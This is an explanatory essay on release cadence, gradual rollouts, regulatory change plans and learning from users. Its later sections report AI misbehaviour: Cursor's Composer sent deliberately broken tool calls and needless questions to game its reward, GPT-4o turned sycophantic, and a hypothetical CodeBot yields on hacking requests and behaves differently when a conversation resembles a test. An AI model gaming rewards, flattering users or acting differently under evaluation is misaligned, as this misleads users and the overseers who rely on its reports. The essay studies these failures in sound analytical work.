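Huang and colleagues define deployment complexity as the number of releases a learner needs to find a near-best policy when each release can collect a large but bounded amount of data. They study tasks with H steps in which d numbers describe each combination of state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those numbers. If each release runs one fixed policy, the learner needs at least on the order of dH releases in the worst case. If a release may mix policies, for example by assigning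 different ones to different users at random, the minimum is still nearly on the order of H. The paper also gives algorithms that need only about that many releases in each case.

One of their examples is medical treatment in stages, where a patient may refuse to continue if a stage doesn't work. Suppose a treatment has twelve stages, each with ten possible drugs, only one of which works, and patients continue only if they get that drug. A hospital that knows nothing can try each of the 1,000 drug combinations for the first three stages on a different patient. One patient gets through, which reveals the right drugs for those stages but almost nothing about the fourth. The next release can start with these three drugs and learn about the next three stages, so the hospital needs four releases to learn the right drugs for all twelve.

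Larger releases help only slowly, because each additional stage learned in a release requires ten times as many patients. Learning all twelve stages in one release would take a trillion patients. The definition therefore has to limit the data per release, since without a limit one impossibly large release would always be enough.

The hospital could also use ten patients per release and give each a different drug for the next stage. It would then need twelve releases but only 120 patients. If all patients in a release had to get the same drugs, the hospital could test only one new drug per release. Identifying the right drug would then take up to nine releases for each stage, or 108 in all.

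For problems with a limited number of states, Zhang and colleagues combine this result with the one for bandits. Their learner keeps near-optimal regret over K episodes of H steps each, using on the order of H + log log K batches, all planned in advance. For a task with twelve steps and a million episodes, that is about 16 batches, ignoring constants. The log log K term is the same as for bandits, and the H term comes from having to explore the steps in order. They also prove that at least on the order of H/log_A K + log log K batches are necessary, where A is the number of actions.

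These are worst cases. Huang and colleagues note that fewer releases may be enough if the learner's starting situations cover the whole task well. For example, a hospital that could enrol patients already at different stages of treatment could learn about all the stages at once.

### A review of one day or one month

The total delay from reviews depends on how many releases must happen one after another. Suppose the cinema has 10,000 visitors a day and its trial has shown that preview B is better. While it waits for approval to show only B, half its visitors still see A, so it loses 250 clicks a day, or 7,500 over a one-month review. If visitors' tastes stay the same, this loss happens only once.

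The hospital has to wait for a review before every release. Suppose it can enrol 100 patients a day and sees the results immediately. The table gives the total time for reviews and enrolment:

| Patients per release | Releases | Total patients | One-day reviews | 30-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 13 days | 361 days |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 12 days | 186 days |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 44 days | 160 days |
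| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 303 days | 390 days |

With one-day reviews, the fastest plan takes 12 days. With 30-day reviews, the fastest plan takes 160 days and involves nearly seven times as many patients, most of whom get a drug that doesn't work. Slow reviews can therefore increase the number of people exposed to experiments, because they make large releases more attractive. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, twelve releases in a row would take two and a half days.

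Delay slows learning only slightly when each batch can test many things at once, but a lot when each lesson depends on the one before. An operator with slow reviews should test as many different things in each release as it safely can. It may also be able to shorten the reviews by agreeing on the tests in advance. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) cites guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify beforehand how they will develop and evaluate planned changes.

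Waiting also has a benefit, because a version trained on little new data may be worse than the one it replaces. Zhou and colleagues calculate how long to wait to limit the expected number of such bad updates. Halving the improvement relative to its random variation makes the best wait four times as long. A stricter safety limit adds less delay. Reducing the expected number of bad updates over 1,000 periods from 1 to 0.1 lengthens the waits by about a third. But they assume that the choice of version to release doesn't affect the data available for training later ones. The hospital's problem is that it does, so the extra delay there could be much larger.

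### How to tell whether learning is sequential

Learning is sequential if the system needs the results of one release before it can collect useful data for the next. The simplest test is to vary the batch size and count the trials the system needs to reach the same performance. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, summarise the result in one number, the sample-cost exponent. It is 0 if batch size makes no difference and 1 if doubling the batch size doubles the trials needed.

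One experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, using batches of 512 to 8,192 answers. The exponent was 0.15 with small training steps and 0.44 with steps ten times larger. With the larger steps, the model needed 2.3 times as many answers to reach 15% accuracy with batches of 4,096 as with batches of 512. Going from 512 to 1,536 required few extra answers, so within some range, updating less often seems to require almost no extra data.

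However, a positive exponent doesn't prove that the lessons depend on one another. Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the training method, which took fewer but longer steps with large batches and so made less progress from the same data. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by retraining the model fully on all the data after each batch.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a language model on simulated human choices between pairs of answers. One learner collected all its data with the original model. A second retrained from scratch after every 25,600 choices, producing about eight models over 200,000 choices, and did much better. This suggests that the learning was partly sequential, because an improved model produces answers that the original rarely would, and choices between those answers give new information.

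The best learner updated after every 64 choices and needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the first learner achieved with more than 200,000. Frequent updating alone can't account for this tenfold gain, because the best learner also picked the pairs of answers that would be most informative to compare. A company could use this way of picking pairs even if it released new models less often.

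An operator can run a more direct test on a deployed system. After one release, the operator collects two more batches of data of the same size, one with the old policy and one with an updated policy, then adds each batch separately to the original data and trains a new policy on each combined set. If the two new policies perform about equally well, the operator could have collected all the data in one release. If the one trained with the updated policy's data is much better, the system needed the updated release to keep learning.

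If each release keeps producing situations that were almost absent from all earlier logs, the system is probably learning in sequence, and a faster review would speed it up more than a larger batch of data. In the hospital, for example, no patient gets far beyond the third stage until the second release, whereas the cinema's trial includes both previews on the first day.

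## Whether gradual release slows what is learned from users

Even after a new version passes review, many companies release it to a growing share of users instead of to everyone at once. Xu, Duan and Huang report in *SQR* (2018) that an average release at LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, took four steps of about six days each. Most users therefore wait almost a month for a better version, but gradual release also spares most of them from a worse one.

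### Why a small first stage measures slowly

A ramp typically has a small first stage to catch harm, a larger stage to measure the effect, and then full release. At each stage, the company compares users who have the new version with users who still have the old one. If N users take part, a share p of them has the new version, and results vary between users with variance σ² in both groups, then the variance of the measured difference is

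σ²/(pN) + σ²/((1 − p)N) = σ²/(Np(1 − p)).

With 5% of users exposed, the company needs about 5.3 times as many users in total to measure the same effect as precisely as with an even split. For a given total number of users, precision depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share exposed. This product is largest at an even split, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at 5% exposure.

Suppose the cinema has 10,000 visitors a day, and a new preview raises its click rate from 10% to 11%. The table shows how many visitors the cinema needs for an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary significance test.

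| Share shown the new preview | Total visitors | Days | Visitors shown the new preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 745,000 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 5% | 155,000 | 16 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 82,000 | 8 | 8,200 |
| 25% | 39,000 | 4 | 9,800 |
| 50% | 29,500 | 3 | 14,800 |

Showing the new preview to a smaller share of the audience protects people less than it seems to if the cinema runs the test until it has measured the effect. Cutting that share from 50% to 5% makes the test more than five times as long but only about halves the number of people who see the preview.

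Small stages are much better at catching large faults. Suppose a bug makes the new preview impossible to click. At 1% exposure, 100 visitors see it on the first day. If the preview worked, there would be about a 1 in 38,000 chance that none of them clicked it, so the cinema can be almost certain of the fault within a day.

Gradual release slows learning more than this calculation suggests when a system learns from its own new behaviour. Its training data come only from users who have the new version, so at 5% exposure it gets a tenth of the data it would get at 50%. This matters most when each lesson depends on the one before, as in the hospital's twelve-stage treatment.

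### Too slow and too fast

The calculation also assumes that each day brings new people. Xu and colleagues found that, on LinkedIn, exposing 10% of members for one week gave a much more precise result than exposing 5% for two weeks. With new visitors every day, the two tests would have been almost equally precise. Running a test for longer than a week added little precision, probably because many of the same members kept coming back. On a site like this, a stage that exposes few members may never reveal a small effect, however long it lasts.

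A long release stage with few users can even do more harm than a short one with many. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it at 10% exposure for two weeks loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full exposure, but isn't enough to detect the loss. Two days at 50% exposure is enough, and loses only as much as one day at full exposure.

Other teams at LinkedIn moved too fast, going straight from 10% of users to full release because they thought 10% of millions of users was plenty. That sample could still be too small, because 60% of experiments affected fewer than a tenth of active users, and revenue varies so much between users that even large groups can give unclear results.

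LinkedIn's framework therefore gives each stage its own purpose:

1. Small stages limit risk. They end as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a significant result.
2. A stage at 50% measures the effect. It lasts at least a week, because a single day's data mostly reflect heavy users and because reactions to a redesign can fade.
3. If the servers might not cope, a stage of a day or less at around 75% checks them.
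4. If the effect might change over time, a small group keeps the old version for a month or more.

Most releases need only the first two.

### Automatic stopping rules

LinkedIn built software to decide when a release should move up a step. It calculates the risk of each possible step as

risk = |δ| × r × q,

where δ is the relative change in some metric among the users whom the new version affects, r is the share of users it affects, and q is the share who would receive it. (The software sets minimum values for r and q, so a disastrous change counts as risky even if few people would see it.) Suppose a change cuts a metric by 4% among half of all users, and the company tolerates a risk of 0.5%. The risk is exactly 0.5% at 25% exposure and 1% at 50%, so the release may go to 25% but no further.

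The company doesn't know δ, so each day the software estimates the probability that each step's risk is tolerable and moves to the largest step for which it is above about 83%. If the probability that even the smallest step is too risky is above 99%, the software blocks the release. After seven days without a clear answer, it recommends moving up anyway.

These thresholds favour speed by allowing up to a 20% chance of wrongly judging a step safe, but only a 1% chance of wrongly judging it too risky. Xu and colleagues accepted the higher risk because LinkedIn had other ways to find bad experiments quickly. They also used a statistical method designed for repeated checks, since repeating an ordinary test every day would give too many false results.

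At 50%, the software waits a week and then checks for metrics that have fallen. Teams watch more than 100 metrics, and an ordinary test on 100 metrics would show about five false changes even if there were no real effect. The software therefore applies the ordinary test only to the few most important metrics and a stricter one to the rest.

Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through the software's rules for the small stages. Under those rules, 71% of the experiments would have reached 50% exposure, after a median of 12 days, about half the time they had taken. At 5% exposure, the software would have moved 58% of the experiments up after one day, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions. This is good evidence that LinkedIn's small stages were longer than necessary.

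The replay is weaker evidence on safety. Every replayed experiment had already spent at least a week at 50%, so the sample left out those that people had stopped early. The software also flagged 29% of the experiments as too risky, and Xu and colleagues think many of these were meant to change the metrics. The risk formula ignores the direction of a change, because a rise in a metric can be a bad sign. So the rule may hold back some of the most valuable improvements until a person reviews them.

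### One risk budget for the whole release

LinkedIn's rule applies to each step separately. *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead gives the whole release one budget for losses, much like the savings in *Conservative Bandits*. Suppose the cinema is willing to lose $500 on a release and at first can't rule out a loss of $1 per visitor. It can show the new version to 500 visitors. If those visitors cost it $50 in total and the results rule out a loss of more than 10 cents per visitor, the remaining $450 lets it show the version to 4,500 people in the next stage.

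The algorithm does this with probabilities. The company sets the budget and the chance it will accept of exceeding it, say 5%. The algorithm divides that chance among the stages, which gives each of ten stages about 0.5%. Before each stage, it does the following:

1. It uses the results so far to estimate the average outcome under each version, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. It predicts the range of possible total losses for any number of users it might add.
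3. It picks the largest number, up to half of all users, that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share.

The company never observes the loss directly, because it can't see what users of the new version would have done with the old one. The algorithm estimates this from the users who still have the old version.

Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. When the new version's effect stayed the same, releases exceeded the budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, below the 5% allowed. This held even when the outcomes didn't follow the bell curve that the algorithm assumes. The gap between 1.5% and 5% suggests that the algorithm could have expanded the release somewhat faster.

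When the new version got worse at every stage, releases exceeded the budget in 18% of runs. The algorithm predicts each stage from earlier ones, so it underestimated later losses. This is a serious problem for adaptive systems, because a system that keeps learning during the ramp is no longer the version tested in the first stage.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that was harmful at first, matched the old one in the fifth stage and was better after that. With a small budget or a low tolerance for risk, the release could fail to reach 50%. Keeping part of the budget for later stages made the ramp faster, because enough was left to expand the release once the version had improved.

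The researchers also applied the method to a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, although they had to simulate individual users from group averages. The schedule chosen by LinkedIn's data scientists roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it held back part of the budget. For this one release, the comparison shows that the data scientists' choice was reasonable, but not that the algorithm would have saved time.

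### What teams learn between steps

Teams can use the early stages of a release to improve the product, which the argument so far leaves out by treating those stages only as a delay before the real measurement. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) describes a LinkedIn advertising product that bid automatically for ad space. In its first stage, the product reached more members and got a higher click-through rate, but campaigns with small target audiences spent less of their budgets, which reduced revenue. The team traced the problem to a single setting that controlled bidding for every campaign. They made the setting adapt to each campaign, confirmed in later stages that this worked, and released the product.

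To estimate how much such changes are worth, Mao and Bojinov compared each new version's effect in its first stage with its effect in its last stage, at 50% exposure, across 1,065 LinkedIn experiments that finished between January and July 2019. The average gain in a measure of user engagement equaled 20.3% of that measure's rise over the previous year. Experiments that started at 1% exposure tended to gain more than those that started at 25%, as expected if teams start with small groups when a product is unfinished.

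The 20.3% estimate is a poor guide to how much LinkedIn gained from iterating. Its p-value was 0.068, which misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The comparison also depends on a version's effect staying constant over time, which it wouldn't if the effect came partly from novelty that wore off. And by the paper's formula, 20.3% is a weighted average over experiments, not their total. If every experiment had gained that much and the gains added up, the measure would have risen by more than 200 times its actual increase.

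Even a solid estimate would not show that slow ramps are better, because a team can also improve a product after full release. The early stages help most when a fault would drive users away before the team could fix it. However, the study counts only experiments that reached 50%, so it leaves out the value of stopping bad ones before that point.

### Medical devices that learn

Regulators decide which changes to medical devices may reach users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission when the device needs to change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The European Union has similar rules, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes.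 When they do, the rules prevent any learning from use.

In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the FDA what changes it expects to make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the FDA issued in final form in August 2025.

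In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA explains which changes may qualify. A manufacturer may retrain a model on new data to make it more accurate, adapt it to a different scanner, or tune it for a group of patients within the approved population, provided the device keeps its intended use. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates and suggests clear bounds on them, but it recommends that any plan contain only a limited number of specific changes.

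One of the guidance's invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. If retraining reduces false alarms and the software still detects enough real emergencies, the manufacturer can release the new model under its plan. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new submission to offer this ability, because the plan didn't include it. Plans can speed up expected improvements but not unexpected ones, which may be the most valuable thing a system learns from use.

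Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and co-authors found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Use may be growing, since Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 12 records that mentioned plans among 86 authorisations in one quarter, although a mention may not mean that the FDA authorised a plan.

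One of the few published updates made under a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared Fibresolve's second version with the one the FDA authorised in 2024. On the same 300 patients, the new version recognised three more of the 83 people with the disease and correctly cleared three more of the 217 without it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the update met the plan's requirement that it not be much worse than the original.

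Fibresolve shows that a manufacturer can develop and test a substantial change under a plan. But the team trained the new version on the same group of patients as the old one, and the improvement came from a new type of model and from adding each patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The example therefore doesn't show that plans help devices learn from their users.

None of this evidence measures the pace of updates directly. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that, without good plans, reviews could delay improvements that would help patients. That is plausible, but testing it would require the dates when improvements were ready and when patients received them.

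### Do ramps cost more than they save?

The answer depends on how often releases are bad, how bad they are, and how long the first stage lasts. Suppose a good release gains the cinema 100 clicks a day, a bad one loses it 1,000, and the cinema takes a day to recognise a bad one, however many users see it. With a first stage at 5%, the cinema loses 50 clicks to a bad release instead of 1,000, which is 950 fewer. It also forgoes 95 clicks for each day a good release stays at 5%.

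If the first stage lasts one day, the ramp is a net benefit when more than about one release in eleven is bad. If it lasts six days, as LinkedIn's did on average, more than three releases in eight must be bad. The extra five days add no protection in this example, because the cinema has already found the fault. So the claim that ramps slow innovation seems right about stages that continue after they stop adding protection, but it is a weak argument against a short first stage.

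A first stage of several days can be worthwhile, even when bad releases are rare, if they do lasting damage that takes days to appear. Users who leave may not come back when the company withdraws the release, and withdrawing it doesn't undo a patient's injury. But a gradual release catches only the harm that someone measures, and companies have had to withdraw language-model updates after releasing them to everyone.

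Frequent updates make gradual release harder. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so more than 30 versions could come out during a week-long release to half of users. A company that updates this often could keep a random group of users on a frozen version for a month and compare them with users who get every update. This would show whether the updates help overall but not which ones did harm, so the company would still need a quick check on each one.

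### Data that would settle it

A company with thousands of releases a year could randomly assign each one to a short or a long first stage, with the same stopping rules for both. After six months, it would compare the total effect of each schedule on all users, counting those who left and the cost of repairs. It would also have to count the releases it stopped, because leaving them out would hide most of the benefit of caution.

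The company could separate the value of waiting from the value of making changes by letting teams modify the product between steps in only half of the releases on each schedule. If the long schedule did better only when teams could make changes, its advantage would come from those changes. For systems that learn from users, the company should also test each system's performance on fixed dates, since a slow rollout might delay the next improvement as well as the current one.

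A regulator could compare similar medical devices with and without change control plans, since it can't easily assign devices to different rules at random. For each update, it would need to know when the manufacturer had a better model ready, when patients began to benefit, how well the model worked on new patients, and whether the manufacturer later had to withdraw it. The plans would have sped up useful learning if patients benefited sooner after a better model was ready, the updates worked at least as well, and there were no more withdrawals.

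## Whether fast learning from users teaches the right thing

A gradual rollout protects users only if the company can tell a good version from a bad one. This gets harder when a system learns from users' reactions, because the company may use the same reactions to train a new version and to judge it. If users reward the wrong thing, the system can get worse while its scores go up.

### How most language models change

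A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen model and then release it. Users' reactions can affect only a later version, which goes through the same steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety testing relies on the freeze, because people then use the same model the evaluators tested.

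Anthropic and OpenAI still worked this way in late 2026. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic never changes the weights behind an existing model ID and releases each update under a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that developers can lock in a fixed snapshot of the company's models. Its *Model Release Notes* list dated updates to ChatGPT, including two to the same model 13 days apart in March 2026. Grok may be an exception. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reports that Grok 4.20 improves every week from real-world use, but the source is a seller's blog, which is weak evidence, and the weekly updates could still be separate, tested versions.

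A model's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. Anthropic warns that changes to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers, can slightly alter how a model behaves. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on the "Extended" setting, and restored it on 4 February.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor took the opposite approach, first with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

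0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing it only if p is above 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. If they had accepted a quarter of the old model's suggestions, they rejected about 28% fewer with the new one.

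Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects users' reactions and trains again every 1.5 to 2 hours. A company that spent a month reviewing each version could repeat this cycle only once a month, unless it trained on data from an outdated version.

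Composer, Cursor's coding model, carries out whole tasks. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the results are good, the new version goes live about five hours after the cycle began. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks.

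Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of these updates to Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but look real, and they are on things users care about. The tests don't show that retraining every five hours beats retraining every month, because they didn't include a slower learner for comparison. The first two measures may also be close to what the training rewarded. If so, they are weak evidence that the reward was right.

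The main argument for live training is that nobody can simulate users well. A company can copy the computer a coding model works on, but the person who directs the work is much harder to copy. Any simulated user is itself a model with errors, and training with real users keeps the coding model from learning to suit those errors.

That is a good reason to learn from real users, though not necessarily every few hours. Much of Composer's progress has also come from simulation. Composer 2 trained on a large set of coding tasks in imitations of real Cursor sessions, and Cursor credits the gains in Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. (SpaceXAI has since bought the company, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and Cursor is now called Grok Build.)

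### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending formatted requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0, which is better than trying whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is never better than trying.

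A second fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Nothing in the reward made it worth going back to editing, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply if the team had not noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

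Tab's reward is similar, since showing nothing earns 0. This is the right incentive for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, and it taught Tab good judgement. The same kind of reward taught Composer to avoid work. Someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer only asks questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users object when they don't get what they need, so each trick works as a bug report. But they also say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want. In both cases it didn't, and engineers had to find and fix the fault.

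Simulated training produces bad habits too. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. The team could correct these habits before any customer saw them, which isn't possible when customers provide the training data.

### When users like the wrong thing

Real users expose a trick only if they dislike the result. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

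The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises a bad plan, long before the plan fails.

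A small change in how much each reward counts can reverse what a model learns. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 1 and raises the users' rating by 2. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, flattery changes the total reward by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training discourages it. If ratings have 40% of the weight, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

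OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on a Thursday and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already asked a sample of users, and their feedback had wrongly favored the new version.

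OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its experts spent significant time with each new model, so infrequent updates don't prevent this kind of mistake by themselves. They do give people time to notice it, as some of the testers did, but nobody can spend days with a version that lasts only five hours. In the three days between the start of the release and the diagnosis, a company on Cursor's schedule could have released about 14 more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

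Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It added sycophancy tests, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. These changes may delay releases, but they would probably have prevented this one. Other developers also test for sycophancy. Anthropic, for example, ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model check for misleading behaviour, including flattery.

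Harm that a company already measures is much easier to catch. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week of releasing it, after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of responses.

### Limits on how far an update may move a model

Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from a reference version, such as the last one that passed a full evaluation. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model gives answer y with probability π(y) and the reference gives it with probability π_ref(y), the divergence is

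KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. With a KL penalty, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the penalty counts.

Suppose the reference version of a coding model asks a question on 10% of hard tasks and attempts the rest. Raising this share to 20% gives a divergence of 0.044 (with natural logarithms), and raising it to 50% gives 0.51. Now suppose a fault in the reward means that asking scores 0.4 higher than attempting the task. Without a penalty on divergence, training pushes the share towards 100%. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of asking by e^(0.4/β), so the share rises to 14% if β is 1, 23% if β is 0.4, and 86% if β is 0.1.

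The penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it would hold the model back just as much if asking really were worth 0.4 more. It limits new behaviour most. Raising an action to half of all responses gives a divergence of 0.51 if the reference takes that action 10% of the time, but 2.8 if the reference takes it 0.1% of the time. This is the best argument for dropping the penalty, because a model may have to learn methods that its reference almost never uses.

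The argument for keeping a KL penalty is that a reward covers only part of what people want from a model, and training can damage the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which further training on entirely harmless data eroded a model's safety training. *ContinualDrive* (2026) found something similar when it updated driving planners on real driving records, one type of situation at a time. In closed-loop tests, where the planner's own choices affect what happens next, no update method measurably improved on the deployed planner. In a much larger set of tests, every final version did worse. Training on all the situations together recovered much of the loss, so learning them one after another probably caused a good part of it. These results make forgetting a serious concern, but they don't show that a KL penalty is the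 right remedy.

Composer 2 improved a lot even though its training was regularised with a KL divergence penalty. Its average score rose, and so did its best score over several attempts at the same task, which suggests it found solutions that it could rarely reach before. It might have learned faster without the penalty.

The divergence can also be hard to measure. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. One common estimator is accurate when two models are close but very poor when they are far apart, which is when a limit matters most. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart, the true divergence is 4.5. Estimates from a single sample have a standard deviation of about 90 with this estimator, compared with 3 for the plain logarithm of the probability ratio. The Composer 2 team used the plain logarithm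 for this reason.

A developer can instead protect one important behaviour and leave the rest free to change. *SafeAnchor* (2026) adapts a language model to one field after another and tests after each how many of 200 harmful requests it still refuses. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than a set fraction of its original value, the model gets 200 steps of repair training on a mixture of safety examples and data from the current field. With an original rate of 95% and a tolerance of 5%, repair would start once the model refused 180 or fewer requests. Repair recovered 2.7 points of safety. Doubling the number of steps recovered only another 0.2 points and reduced performance in the new field by 0.4. Most of the available protection therefore came with little loss of useful learning.

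### Evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if a model keeps learning while people use it, its safety evaluation goes out of date. In its example, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot refuses to help with hacking when evaluators test it. After release, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If training rewards satisfying users, CodeBot learns to give in when people object, and after thousands of conversations it may refuse far less often than it did in the test, even though nobody has attacked it. It could also pick up hacking techniques from legitimate experts, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test.

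Cursor's practice falls between the two cycles, because each version of Composer stays fixed while the company tests it. But an outside evaluator who needed two weeks would finish long after Cursor had replaced that version. Continuous testing isn't a complete answer either, because if the model learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without being safe.

The initiative proposes a drift bound, which requires a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. If it moves further, they have to test it again. The initiative also suggests logging what a model learns from use, and keeping the parts that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

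A regulator would have to choose the distance measure carefully. *RADE* (2026) proposes the share of requests on which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This measure is easy to understand and identifies the requests that someone should inspect. But small changes between consecutive versions can add up. If each update changes the outcome on a different 0.1% of requests, a model updated every five hours could differ from the evaluated version on about 14% of requests after 30 days. The bound therefore has to be measured from the evaluated version, and each new evaluation can set a new reference so that the model can keep improving.

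An average can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model goes from complying with 1% of those requests to complying with 99%. The average KL divergence over all requests is only about 0.00045. A harmless rise in clarifying questions from 10% to 20% on every request would give a figure about 100 times larger. So a drift bound needs separate limits for the behaviours that matter most. In one test, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found a change in particular dimensions that a single overall score would have missed.

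The same paper examines how large a change a finding of "no change" could miss. If a model gives the same type of outcome on all 200 requests in a random sample, the true share of changed outcomes could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. For a model that handles a million requests a day, that would be up to about 15,000 changed outcomes daily.

### What freezing a model costs

Frozen models keep making mistakes that people have already found. If CodeBot's training ended in January, its training data doesn't cover a software library released in March, and it can repeat an error in a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the same pattern in deployed systems, which are often no better on day 500 than on day one.

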